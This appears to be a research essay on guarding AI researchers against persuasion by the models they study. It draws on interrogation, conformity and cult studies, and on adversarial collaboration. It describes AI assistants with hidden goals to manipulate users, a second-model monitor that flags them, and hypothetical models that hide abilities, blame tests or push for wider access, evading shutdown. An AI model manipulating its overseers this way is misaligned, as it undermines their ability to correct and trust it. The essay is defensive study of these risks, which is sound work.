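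About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher entered the isolation cells of 85 trainees and showed them a photograph of a man who had not interrogated them. The researcher asked, for example, whether their interrogator had given them anything to eat, but never said that the man in the photograph was the interrogator. Other trainees received false details later, in leading questions on a memory questionnaire. The table compares both groups with trainees who received no false information.

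| What trainees reported | No false information | False information |
|---|---|---|
| The interrogator wore glasses | 3% | 20% |
| The room had a telephone | 10% | 98% |
| The interrogator had a weapon | 3% | 27% |
| The man in the photograph was the interrogator | 8% | 76% |

The telephone result may overstate how many memories changed. The questionnaire asked trainees to describe the telephone, and exhausted people may have gone along with the question without remembering a telephone. The photograph result is more convincing, because those trainees later answered neutral questions and had the option to say that their interrogator wasn't among the pictures.

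False information was more effective when it involved familiar people. Some trainees watched a video of a speech they had all attended, doctored to show the instructors carrying weapons. When they knew the instructors in the video, 51% later reported weapons at the speech, compared with 11% when the instructors were strangers. A researcher might likewise be less critical of a false detail in a summary written by the assistant they use every day.

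The study had no rested group, so it can't show how much fatigue or fear contributed, but it does show that a question can introduce false information. For example, a model's question "Did you check the second run, after the grader crashed?" includes the claim that the grader crashed. Researchers can catch such details more easily if they keep the log open during the session. This is more dependable than writing an early account, which has not consistently protected witnesses from misinformation.

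### What resistance training teaches

The trainees attended survival school partly to learn how to resist interrogation and propaganda. Much of the course is secret, but Morgan and colleagues describe classroom teaching followed by practice under pressure, including a speech in praise of a hostile political system. The speech gives trainees a realistic sense of how earlier prisoners came to provide useful propaganda.

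The US military's Code of Conduct tells prisoners to give their name, rank, service number and date of birth, and to avoid answering other questions as best they can. It also forbids disloyal statements. These rules mostly limit what prisoners say and do, so a prisoner can follow them even while wondering whether the interrogator is right. Researchers can likewise follow limits on their actions even while wondering whether the AI is right.

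There is little public evidence that the training works. Morgan and colleagues thought trained personnel were unlikely to be more suggestible than civilians, but their study had no untrained comparison group. It shows only that the training did not prevent false memories. They didn't test whether trainees give away fewer secrets or resist political arguments better, which are closer to the course's purpose. Morgan told the Yale Daily News (2013) that people assume this kind of memory distortion wouldn't happen to them.

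### How long to talk and when to stop

A proposal on an AI safety forum sets out rules for the people who first talk to a new model. They would begin with text only, exchange no more than about one message every four minutes, and take an hour's break after each hour of contact. The rules are a preliminary sketch, and nobody has tested them together.

Limiting contact to text doesn't prevent persuasion, since the AI in Hackenburg's study persuaded people through text. Wood and Quinn found that warnings gave more protection against audio and video messages than against written ones, though they placed little weight on the difference. Neither finding shows whether a model would be more persuasive in speech than in writing. A good reason to prefer text is that it leaves a transcript colleagues can search.

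The limit on messages has better support. Restricting Hackenburg's AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length removed its lead over them, though it stayed persuasive. The forum's rule also needs a limit on length, because at 15 messages an hour and the AI's usual 294 words each, a researcher would still read about 4,400 words of argument an hour.

Hackenburg's AI typically changed people's views in about 14 minutes, so a one-hour limit won't keep a researcher from being persuaded. It may, however, stop them from becoming too tired to check what they read. Half an hour would be a reasonable starting point for an interview about one question, but no study identifies the best limit.

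The evidence for the enforced break is weaker still. No experiment has compared an hour's break with none, and the length of the break probably matters less than what the researcher does during it. Checking two claims or having lunch with a colleague would bring in something from outside the conversation, while rereading the transcript would not. One forum user describes taking a week away from language models and talking to other people before deciding how much further to go with the models, which seems sensible but is only an anecdote.

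Short sessions miss behaviour that appears only in long conversations. For example, a team can't study how a model reinforces delusions in half an hour. The team could have a program play the user and then read the transcript in parts, but this would miss anything the model does only with real people.

A fixed finishing time is also fairer than letting the course of the argument decide when to stop. If a researcher stops whenever the model starts to sound convincing, they will hear only its weaker arguments and keep their original view too easily. If they carry on until they win or give in, the model has the advantage because it doesn't tire. With a fixed time, they stop as agreed and evaluate the argument afterwards.

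A researcher might still have reason to stop early if they start to doubt something they saw in a log and can't check it immediately, become too tired to follow the argument, feel an urge to act on it at once, or want to keep the conversation from colleagues. These signs come from interrogation research and common sense, not from trials with AI. The researcher may not notice them, so a colleague or a timer should end the session where possible. Paired interviewers could watch each other for them.

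### Decisions that have to wait

Some decisions should be off limits during a session, including promises to the model and changes to its access, its test results, the safety report or the session rules. A researcher who wants to make one of these decisions can write down what they want to do and why, then take it to colleagues later. Waiting does little harm in most research, where few decisions are urgent enough to make in the middle of an interview.

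It is harder to say how long the restriction should last afterwards. One precedent is the cooling-off period in consumer law. In the United States, people who buy from a door-to-door seller can often cancel within three business days. But a cooling-off period protects only buyers who change their minds in that time, and a researcher may be just as convinced after three days.

Hackenburg's follow-up suggests that waiting alone does little in the short term. If the AI's effect faded at a constant rate over the 5 to 10 months before the follow-up, between 84% and 92% of it would have remained after two weeks. Forgetting is often fastest at the start, so the true figure could be lower, but nobody measured it. A two-week delay is therefore useful mainly because it gives people time to run a test or find a mistake. Without a planned check, the researcher will probably make the same decision two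 weeks later.

Tying the restriction to a check makes more sense than tying it to a date alone. In the earlier example of a model that blamed a faulty test, the failure would stay in the safety report until the audit was complete, even if that took six weeks. A date is still useful as a minimum because it prevents a persuaded researcher from rushing through a weak check the same afternoon.

The forum proposal goes further and would give the people who talk to new models no power to change code or access permissions. This has no direct evidence behind it either, but it doesn't rely on anyone's willpower. Interviewers would still need to read logs, or they would have to rely on the model's account of what happened. The rule is weakest if a persuaded interviewer can persuade the colleagues who control access. The proposal assumes that a person is less effective at passing on a model's influence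 than the model was at exerting it, but interviewers can repeat the model's best argument to colleagues who trust them and haven't read the conversation.

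## Choosing a partner and keeping a group from drifting together

If a model persuades a researcher during an interview, the researcher will probably tell a colleague first. That colleague may ask a question that exposes a mistake, or may make the same mistake. A team can prepare by appointing a red-team partner, a colleague assigned to look for faults in the researcher's reasoning and signs of undue influence. Nobody has tested such partners on researchers who study persuasive AI, but there is useful evidence on conformity, dissent and second opinions.

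### What the partner does

Before contact, the partner reads the belief record and objects to anything vague. After the session, ideally on the same day, they question the researcher. They can ask how sure the researcher is now, which reasons in the record no longer hold, and which new evidence came from somewhere other than the model. They should also ask what the researcher wants to do next, because a strong urge to widen the model's access is worth knowing about even if the researcher turns out to be right.

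The partner also needs the power to pause the sessions. Otherwise a persuaded researcher can listen to the partner's concerns and carry on. Partners will sometimes be wrong, so a team might limit each pause to two working days, after which someone else decides whether to resume. The partner shouldn't report to the researcher, since few people will readily stop their own manager's project.

It is harder to decide how much of the conversation the partner should see.

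| What the partner sees | What they can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The live conversation | Tiredness, a missed finishing time, a claim that nobody is checking | The model can persuade both people at once |
| The transcript, afterwards | False details, dropped questions, the point where the researcher's view moved | The partner still reads the model's arguments, though the model can't answer their doubts |
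| A summary and the logs | A change of view that the evidence doesn't support | The partner can't see how the change happened and depends on whoever wrote the summary |

The forum proposal for handling new models favours partners who take part in the interviews. Each interviewer would be paired with someone from a very different background, and the two would not talk to each other directly. One would approve the model's replies before the other saw them. Different backgrounds seem worth having. Suppose a bad argument would persuade 40% of people. It would persuade both interviewers only 16% of the time if they react independently, but closer to 40% of the time if they share the same training and intuitions, because whatever convinces one will usually convince the other.

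A partner who stays away from the system avoids this problem, but has less information to work from. A team that can spare two people could have one read the transcript and the other see only the belief record, the logs and a list of the researcher's new claims. With only one partner, keeping them away is safer, because the effect of reading the transcript can't be undone and they can still read it later. The researcher, not the model, should write the list of claims, with the evidence for each. An entry such as "The grader scores refusals as failures; see lines 40 to 60" gives the partner something to check without repeating the model's argument.

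### What one ally can do

The best-known evidence for having an ally comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments, which Deutsch and Gerard later adapted. As in their face-to-face version, the other group members were actors, who gave the same wrong answer on most trials. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that students went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one other group member answered correctly, students went along with the wrong answer only about a quarter as often.

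Asch also found that an ally who gave a different wrong answer still made students more independent, so a partner may help even when they are mistaken about the model. In another version, the ally answered correctly at first and then joined the majority, and the students' errors rose to roughly the level Asch had found without an ally. Errors rose much less when the ally left the room instead. A researcher may therefore lose most of the benefit of having a partner if the model persuades the partner too, which is another reason to limit the partner's exposure to it.

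These results, like Deutsch and Gerard's, apply best to a researcher who has seen clear evidence and faces pressure without new reasons. They apply less to someone who is alone with a model and can't find the flaw in its argument.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view, whatever that person believes. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared three versions of this role with a person who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the assigned advocates, perhaps because people discount objections from someone who is only doing a job. The experiment measured people's ideas, not whether they reached the right conclusion, so it is weaker evidence that sincere dissent prevents mistakes.

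The result is awkward for red-team partners, who are also doing an assigned job. But a team can assign someone to check the reasoning without telling them what to conclude, and the partner can then say what they really think. It also helps to pick someone who already disagrees. If the researcher gives a 25% probability to the claim that a test is defective, a partner at 10% will probably examine the model's excuse more closely than one at 60%. The partner at 10% may also be too slow to accept a real defect, so teams should rotate the job among people with different views. (Opponents can go further and design a joint study.)

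### Private advice from a second model

A second AI system could also watch for undue influence. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 online participants, who each made four decisions with the help of an AI assistant. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal of steering them to a worse choice. The researchers randomly gave some participants a second model, which read the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected signs of manipulation, but couldn't block or rewrite anything.

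The manipulative assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time without the second model and 30.4% of the time with it. The second model's advice worked better for some decisions than for others.

| Decision | Fall in the manipulative assistant's success (points) |
|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | 45 |
| How much file access to give a coding agent | 39 |
| Which business plan to present | 38 |
| Which candidate to hire | 19 |

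The drop for hiring could be due to chance. Nobody in the trial decided without an assistant, so the success rates also include people who would have made the worse choice anyway. This affects the 65.4% figure more than the difference between the groups.

The second model also reduced the success of good assistants by an average of 8.6 points. Its false alarms did the most harm in the hiring and investment decisions, where it sometimes flagged honest discussion of trade-offs as steering. They did less harm in the file-access task, where people who refused a justified request usually offered a narrower alternative, such as pasting in the text the agent needed.

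Whether the advice is worth having depends on how often assistants are manipulative. If m is that share, and both kinds of bad decision cost the same, the gains and losses are equal when

35.0m = 8.6(1 − m)

This gives m = 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. If fewer than one assistant in five is manipulative, the second model does more harm than good. This assumes that giving in to a manipulative assistant is as harmful as rejecting a good one, which is rarely true. If giving in is ten times as harmful, the break-even share falls to about 2.4%. Constant advice from a second model therefore makes little sense for everyday coding help, but it may well be worthwhile when researchers interview a model they already distrust.

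Each alert is fairly weak evidence. In simulations where language models stood in for the participants, Wachowiak and colleagues found that the second model sent a little over twice as many high-risk alerts about manipulative assistants as about honest ones. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a high-risk alert should raise a researcher's estimate of the chance of manipulation from 10% to about 18%. Medium-risk alerts were more common with honest assistants. An alert is a good reason to reread a passage or call the human partner, but it is too weak to justify rejecting everything the assistant has said.

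The simulations also suggest that the adviser doesn't need to be as capable as the system it watches. Manipulative assistants succeeded in 34.7% of simulated conversations without an adviser, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as strong as the assistant. In a separate comparison, the assistants succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the adviser explained its concerns than when it could only send a fixed warning. The simulated participants followed the advice much more closely than people did, so these figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting how well they would protect a researcher.

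In the human trial, giving the assistant a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge made no clear difference to its success. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, but there isn't yet much reason to take up the forum proposal's option of choosing interviewers who have little information about themselves online.

A more serious limitation is that the adviser is another language model. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and a researcher who relies on it has exchanged one source of influence for another. The trial also didn't test an assistant that was trying to deceive the adviser. A second model is therefore better suited to alerting the human partner than to replacing them.

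### When the whole team has heard the argument

A partner is less useful if the model has already persuaded everyone on the team. Suppose an argument convinces 80% of people when its conclusion is true and 40% when it is false. One colleague being convinced is then evidence for the conclusion with a likelihood ratio of 2. If three colleagues judged the argument independently and were all convinced, the combined ratio would be 8, which would raise a researcher's confidence in the conclusion from 25% to about 73%. If the three always react alike, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's, and the researcher's confidence should rise only to 40%. Colleagues who have the same training, office and AI assistant are probably somewhere in between.

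Drift in a whole team is hard to notice because people normally check their views against those of the people around them. The closest thing to a body of evidence on how it happens is research on new religious movements, often called cults. These groups tried to change people's beliefs through intense contact, and sociologists recorded who joined, stayed and left.

### How many people joined the Unification Church

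In the 1970s, newspapers and worried parents accused the Unification Church of brainwashing young people. Its members regarded its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah. The sociologist Eileen Barker spent years studying the church, at times living in its centres for days or weeks. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she recounts tracking more than a thousand people who signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London during 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left by choice within two years.

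*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book on the study, reports that 10% of those who attended a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. The great majority resisted, even though recruiters never left them alone and withheld important information about the church. The guests had also volunteered to attend, so they were presumably more open to the church than most people.

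This is reassuring for someone who worries that a few long sessions with a model will convert them. But joining the church meant giving up a career and perhaps marrying a stranger chosen by Moon, while a persuaded researcher might only drop an experiment or soften a report. Small percentages can also matter. A system that won over 4% of a company's 500 research staff would have 20 advocates there.

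Barker is also a precedent for researchers who study persuasive systems. She waited about two years until she could study the church on her own terms, which included independent funding and a membership list for choosing interviewees at random. She interviewed members and also compared them with control groups. Critics still accused her of falling under the church's influence. Independent funding and random selection couldn't prove them wrong, but they gave other people a better basis for judging her conclusions than her word alone.

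### Ties inside and outside the group

The evidence is mixed on whether isolation from outsiders helps draw people into cults, though most popular explanations include it. Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) studied a small group on the American West Coast and proposed seven conditions for conversion, including an emotional bond with a member and weak or absent ties to people outside the group. Snow and Phillips's *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980) tested the model on an American Buddhist movement and found little support for it as a whole. Snow and Phillips thought only emotional bonds and intensive interaction were essential. A researcher with plenty of outside friends could therefore still adopt a group's beliefs if they spent enough time with members they liked and trusted.

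Outside ties may matter more for leaving. The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left the Unification Church or one of two other groups with 45 current members. A break in their isolation from the outside world was one of the things that led people to leave. In a later study, Wright and a colleague found that parental disapproval was the most important factor in why people left.

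These findings warrant some caution because, as Dole (1991) points out in *Book Review*, Wright's samples were small, Wright hadn't shown them to be representative, and the groups themselves had provided access to the current members. Dole was convinced that brainwashing exists and Wright was sceptical, so neither was neutral, but the criticisms of the samples are fair.

Leaving a group also means giving things up. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, uses the term "exit costs" for what people have invested in a group and sacrificed for it. It notes that people adjust their beliefs in response to new information, and may leave once the group's beliefs no longer convince them. A researcher's exit costs might include a salary, a visa, shares in the company and most of their friends. Each of these makes it harder to admit having been wrong, though none of them makes a belief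 false.

Members of the Unification Church could discuss things with Barker that they could hardly raise with anyone else, because they saw outsiders as satanic and other members might feel obliged to report any doubts they heard. This is only one researcher's experience, but it suggests that a useful partner understands the work, doesn't share the group's commitments and has no duty to report every doubt to its leaders.

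Trying to force people out of these movements seems to have made matters worse. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Barker writes that the children frequently returned to their movements more fanatical than before, and no longer trusted their parents. Most would probably have left the movements without being forced. A team that thinks a model has persuaded a colleague should pause the sessions and keep talking to the colleague, instead of pressuring them to change their mind.

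### *When Prophecy Fails* and its observers

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) did much to popularize the idea that believers cling harder to a belief once events disprove it. In the book, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area. Martin said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

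No saucer came. In the book's account, Martin then announced a new message: the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. Followers who had avoided reporters now contacted them. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who have one another's support will keep a disproved belief and recruit more eagerly than before. The case became a standard example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts.

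Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date, partly through letters published in a UFO magazine, and it broke up soon afterwards. Martin told another magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the two dozen volumes of her later teachings. Festinger's accounts also conflict. The 1956 book describes only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan as heavily committed, but a year later Festinger wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members had believed completely.

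Kelly also accuses the observers of influencing the group they had come to watch. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he pressed the group to admit the failure, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He later came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer made up a dream about being rescued from a flood. According to the researchers' notes, Martin took the arrival of such newcomers as "independent confirmation of the whole business". The researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

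The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment and could have said more about how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs. Gulyas also doubts that the flaws in this study undermine cognitive dissonance in general. Both points seem reasonable. Martin gave up the prophecy but still believed in the aliens, and her remark about not expecting a physical rescue could as easily be a reinterpretation as an admission. The claim that the failed prophecy strengthened the group is much harder to defend. Kelly cites later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which found that a failed prediction led to more recruitment.

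This is fairly good news for teams that write predictions down. Martin's prophecy had a date, and several followers left as the deadlines passed. Agreeing on a dated prediction about a model gives a team's members a similar occasion to reconsider. They may still give up only that claim and keep the broader beliefs that made it seem plausible, as Martin did.

The charge against the observers is a warning for red-team partners. Someone who pretends to share a group's belief in order to watch the group can end up strengthening that belief. Partners should be open about their role and any disagreement.

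### Groups closer to AI research

The rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to improve their own reasoning, overlaps with AI safety research. A few small groups on its fringes have gone badly wrong. US authorities have linked people associated with one, the Zizians, to several killings, including that of a Border Patrol agent in January 2025. In a much less extreme case, a former member of Leverage Research, an organisation whose research included psychology, has described colleagues doing long and distressing psychological work on one another. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the community, discusses several such groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025).

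These accounts are relevant because the people involved valued careful argument, and that evidently didn't protect them. The accounts can't show how common the problem is, since people rarely write about groups that avoid it. They also rely heavily on the memories of people who left.

People have formed shared beliefs around chatbots too. Adele Lopez's forum essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users, many of them talking to GPT-4o, who thought that their chatbots had awakened. Some posted text that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character, and the same mystical themes, especially spirals, kept reappearing. Two strangers' chatbots may run on the same model and have received the same text, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than that of Martin's planted followers, though a user may mistake it for independent confirmation.

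A research team could make a less extreme version of this mistake if five people each asked the same assistant whether a test was fair and all came to the meeting with the same doubt. Asking who first raised the doubt, and how, would show that it came from the assistant each time. Lopez's essay collects striking cases and can't show how often such beliefs form, but this risk doesn't depend on anyone being deluded.

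### How far the comparison with cults goes

Agreement among an AI company's staff does not make the company a cult, and people can use the word to dismiss an unusual view without examining it. CREST notes that even the term "brainwashing" is now widely discredited. A researcher may come to believe that models deserve moral consideration because they heard a good argument.

The persuaders also differ. Barker's recruiters had about a weekend to win over strangers, while a model may talk to the same researcher every working day for a year and doesn't have to persuade them to come. But a model can't offer most of what seems to have held these movements together, such as meals, marriage and a place in a community. Snow and Phillips's finding about emotional bonds may therefore apply less to a researcher alone with a model than to a team whose members like and trust one another.

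Researchers can also test many of their beliefs, while a member of the Unification Church could hardly test whether Moon was the Messiah. So the comparison is closest for claims that nobody can check soon, such as those about what a model experiences.

### Rules for a team

A few rules seem reasonable despite the gaps in the evidence, because they take little effort and would be useful even if the model were harmless.

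At least one person should stay unexposed to the system throughout a project. They shouldn't interview the model, read its arguments, ask it to summarise the logs, or use another copy of it as an assistant. A small team that works with one model all day may have nobody who qualifies, so it would have to borrow someone from another group or organisation and give them access to the evidence.

Unexposed colleagues also let the team measure drift. For example, three interviewers and three colleagues who see only the logs and test results could record how likely they think it is that a model has been hiding an ability.

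| Group | Average before contact | Average after four weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Unexposed colleagues | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

Both groups saw the same test results, which may explain their shared fall of 0.05. The interviews probably contributed to the other 0.20, but with three people in each group, one unusual person could produce the gap. The interviewers may also have found real evidence, so the team can ask them to pass it on without the model's argument. The change looks justified if the unexposed colleagues also change their minds after seeing a log entry the interviewers found. The team should be more suspicious if only the conversation itself is convincing. Drawing lots for who does the interviews makes the comparison fairer, since volunteers may already be more sympathetic to the model.

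Everyone should record a private judgment before the team discusses what happened. One person can collect a probability and a short reason from each member and show them all at once. Otherwise the first confident speaker may sway the others, and their agreement will be weak evidence of what they would have concluded alone. If four people write 0.30 and one writes 0.85, the team should hear from that person before averaging anything, because they may be the only one the model has fooled or the only one who has read the relevant log.

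Regular contact with people outside the team is also sensible, though the research on isolation is mixed. Confidentiality limits what researchers can tell friends, but they can usually describe the kind of conclusion they have reached without naming the model. A researcher who can't explain a new belief to any outsider, or doesn't want to, should tell their partner.

Finally, an interviewer should be able to stop talking to a model, or move to another project, without giving a reason or losing pay. Researchers should also be free to say that they have changed their minds or that they doubt the team's shared view. If they expect colleagues to treat a change of mind as proof that the model has compromised their judgment, they will hide it, and the partner will have nothing to question. They may also hide their doubts if promotion depends on agreeing with the team. Managers can make both easier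 to admit by making questions about them routine and by staying out of the session where the partner asks.

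## Settling disputes by adversarial collaboration

A partner who questions a researcher after an interview with a model may conclude that the model has fooled the researcher. The researcher may reply that the partner hasn't heard the evidence. More discussion may not help, because the researcher will mostly repeat the model's argument and the partner will discount it for that reason. They could instead try an adversarial collaboration, which doesn't require anyone to prove whose judgment the model has affected. In this kind of study, people who disagree design the research together and agree on predictions and tests in advance.

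Adversarial collaboration is slow, so it makes sense only when an important decision depends on the answer and the two researchers can't find it by checking a file. They also need a question that some feasible test could answer, and each must be willing to accept an unwelcome result. If one of them says no result could change their mind, there is little point in continuing, though colleagues have learned something useful about that person's view.

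### The steps

1. Each person states the other's view until the other agrees that the summary is fair. This may reveal that they mean different things by a word such as "sabotage".
2. They look for the crux, a question whose answer would change at least one person's mind and preferably bring the two closer together.
3. Each writes down what they expect a test to show and how they would interpret a result that went against them.
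4. They agree on the test and on a neutral arbiter, who collects the data, keeps control of it and rules on disagreements about procedure.
5. They agree on deadlines, on what each possible result would mean, and on publishing the outcome whatever it is.

Much of this comes from the protocol that Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman proposed in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (2001) after trying the method themselves. They advise both sides to assume that the first study will be inconclusive, and to let each side propose one more experiment after seeing the results. If either side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other side. They called the method new, but in *Erratum* (2001) they credited three other researchers with using it in 1988.

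In a dispute about a persuasive model, the arbiter should be a colleague of the team who has not been exposed to the model. The arbiter should also ask where each proposed test came from, because a persuaded researcher may in good faith suggest one that the model recommended.

### Linda the bank teller

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group instead of working out probabilities.

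Ralph Hertwig suspected that people would avoid the mistake if they estimated how many women out of 100 fitted each description. He also thought some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, much as "friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues. A higher number for "bank tellers and feminists" than for "bank tellers" would then be correct. In his own experiment in Munich, the effect had disappeared when he wrote "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

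Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that this explained his results. He and Hertwig agreed to test the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig thought would rule out the broader reading. Hertwig predicted that the mistake would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Each participant estimated only one of the descriptions below, sometimes alongside other categories such as high school teachers.

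| Description | With one other category | With no other category | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 25 | 21 | 14 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40 | 22 | 23 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 35 | 23 | Not tested |

The first experiment used one other category and supported Kahneman, because "and are" produced as large an effect as "and". Both men had wrongly expected "who are" to remove the effect. Hertwig then proposed dropping the other category, and his original prediction came true. Kahneman proposed adding five categories and having people start by ranking them, and the effect returned. None of the three had expected the extra categories to matter so much.

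Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed after their three experiments. Kahneman thought two of the experiments had refuted the ambiguity explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. Hertwig did concede that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions prevented the effect. Other researchers could use their test too. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a 2021 replication that found the effect for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. The replication found no effect for a second character, James, whose results had also been less consistent in the original study.

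The extra experiments were probably the most valuable part of the protocol. If the collaboration had ended after one experiment, Kahneman would have looked like the clear winner, or Hertwig would have if that experiment had included no other category. A single test of a model could mislead a team in the same way, so both researchers should have the chance to propose another.

### Two theories of consciousness

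A much larger collaboration compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role in this broadcast. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a network's parts are connected and influence one another. Its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly towards the back of the brain.

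The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues. The consortium included leading supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither, who developed the experiment together. They pre-registered the opposing predictions and what each outcome would mean. The researchers then showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time and measured their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or electrodes inside the skull.

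| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A burst of widespread activity when an image disappears, as well as when it appears | Generally absent when the image disappeared |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Present for some features of the images but not others |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image does | Found |
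| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised with one another for that time | Not found |

Each theory therefore got something right but failed on a prediction its supporters had considered important. The consortium did not declare a winner. That seems fair, and it was easier to defend because the consortium had said in advance what would count against each theory.

Agreement among the collaborators did not prevent a dispute with other researchers. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes 2023, when the consortium announced its first results, as a low point in an already bitter debate. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central claims.

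That objection applies to other adversarial collaborations too. If a prediction isn't essential to a theory, supporters can accept that it failed and keep the theory. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes a related bet from 1998, when the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, but he could do so without giving up integrated information theory, which he supports. Two researchers who disagree about a model should each ask what they would stop believing if their prediction failed, because if they would give up nothing, they haven't found the crux of their disagreement.

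### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

The closest precedents in subject matter are two studies of whether AI will destroy humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast existential risks. It rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The participants included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. The two groups persuaded each other little. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

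Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't argued for long enough or heard the best case for concern, so the institute arranged a longer and more intensive discussion in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported it the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. For eight weeks the two groups debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an extremely long-lasting collapse of civilisation.

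| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |

The sceptics contributed little even to the small fall in the concerned group's forecast. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. The study took place at an unusually eventful time, just after GPT-4 came out.

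Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, while the concerned group expected it in 2045. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust without real-world examples.

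The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. The most promising was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The report illustrates its effect with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael:

- Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart.
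- If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, which would widen the gap to about 30 points.
- If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4%, which would narrow the gap to about 19 points.

The question would narrow Blake and Yael's disagreement by only about 1 point, or 5%, on average, weighting these outcomes by how likely the two thought they were. If it did narrow the disagreement, the most likely reason would be that nothing alarming had happened.

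For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people who currently agreed with them would change their minds. The superforecasters would look to other superforecasters, and the concerned group to prominent alignment researchers. This is reasonable if those people would be responding to new evidence, but it would be a poor crux for a team that shares an AI assistant, because the assistant itself could change the colleagues' minds.

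### What happened in 2025 and 2026

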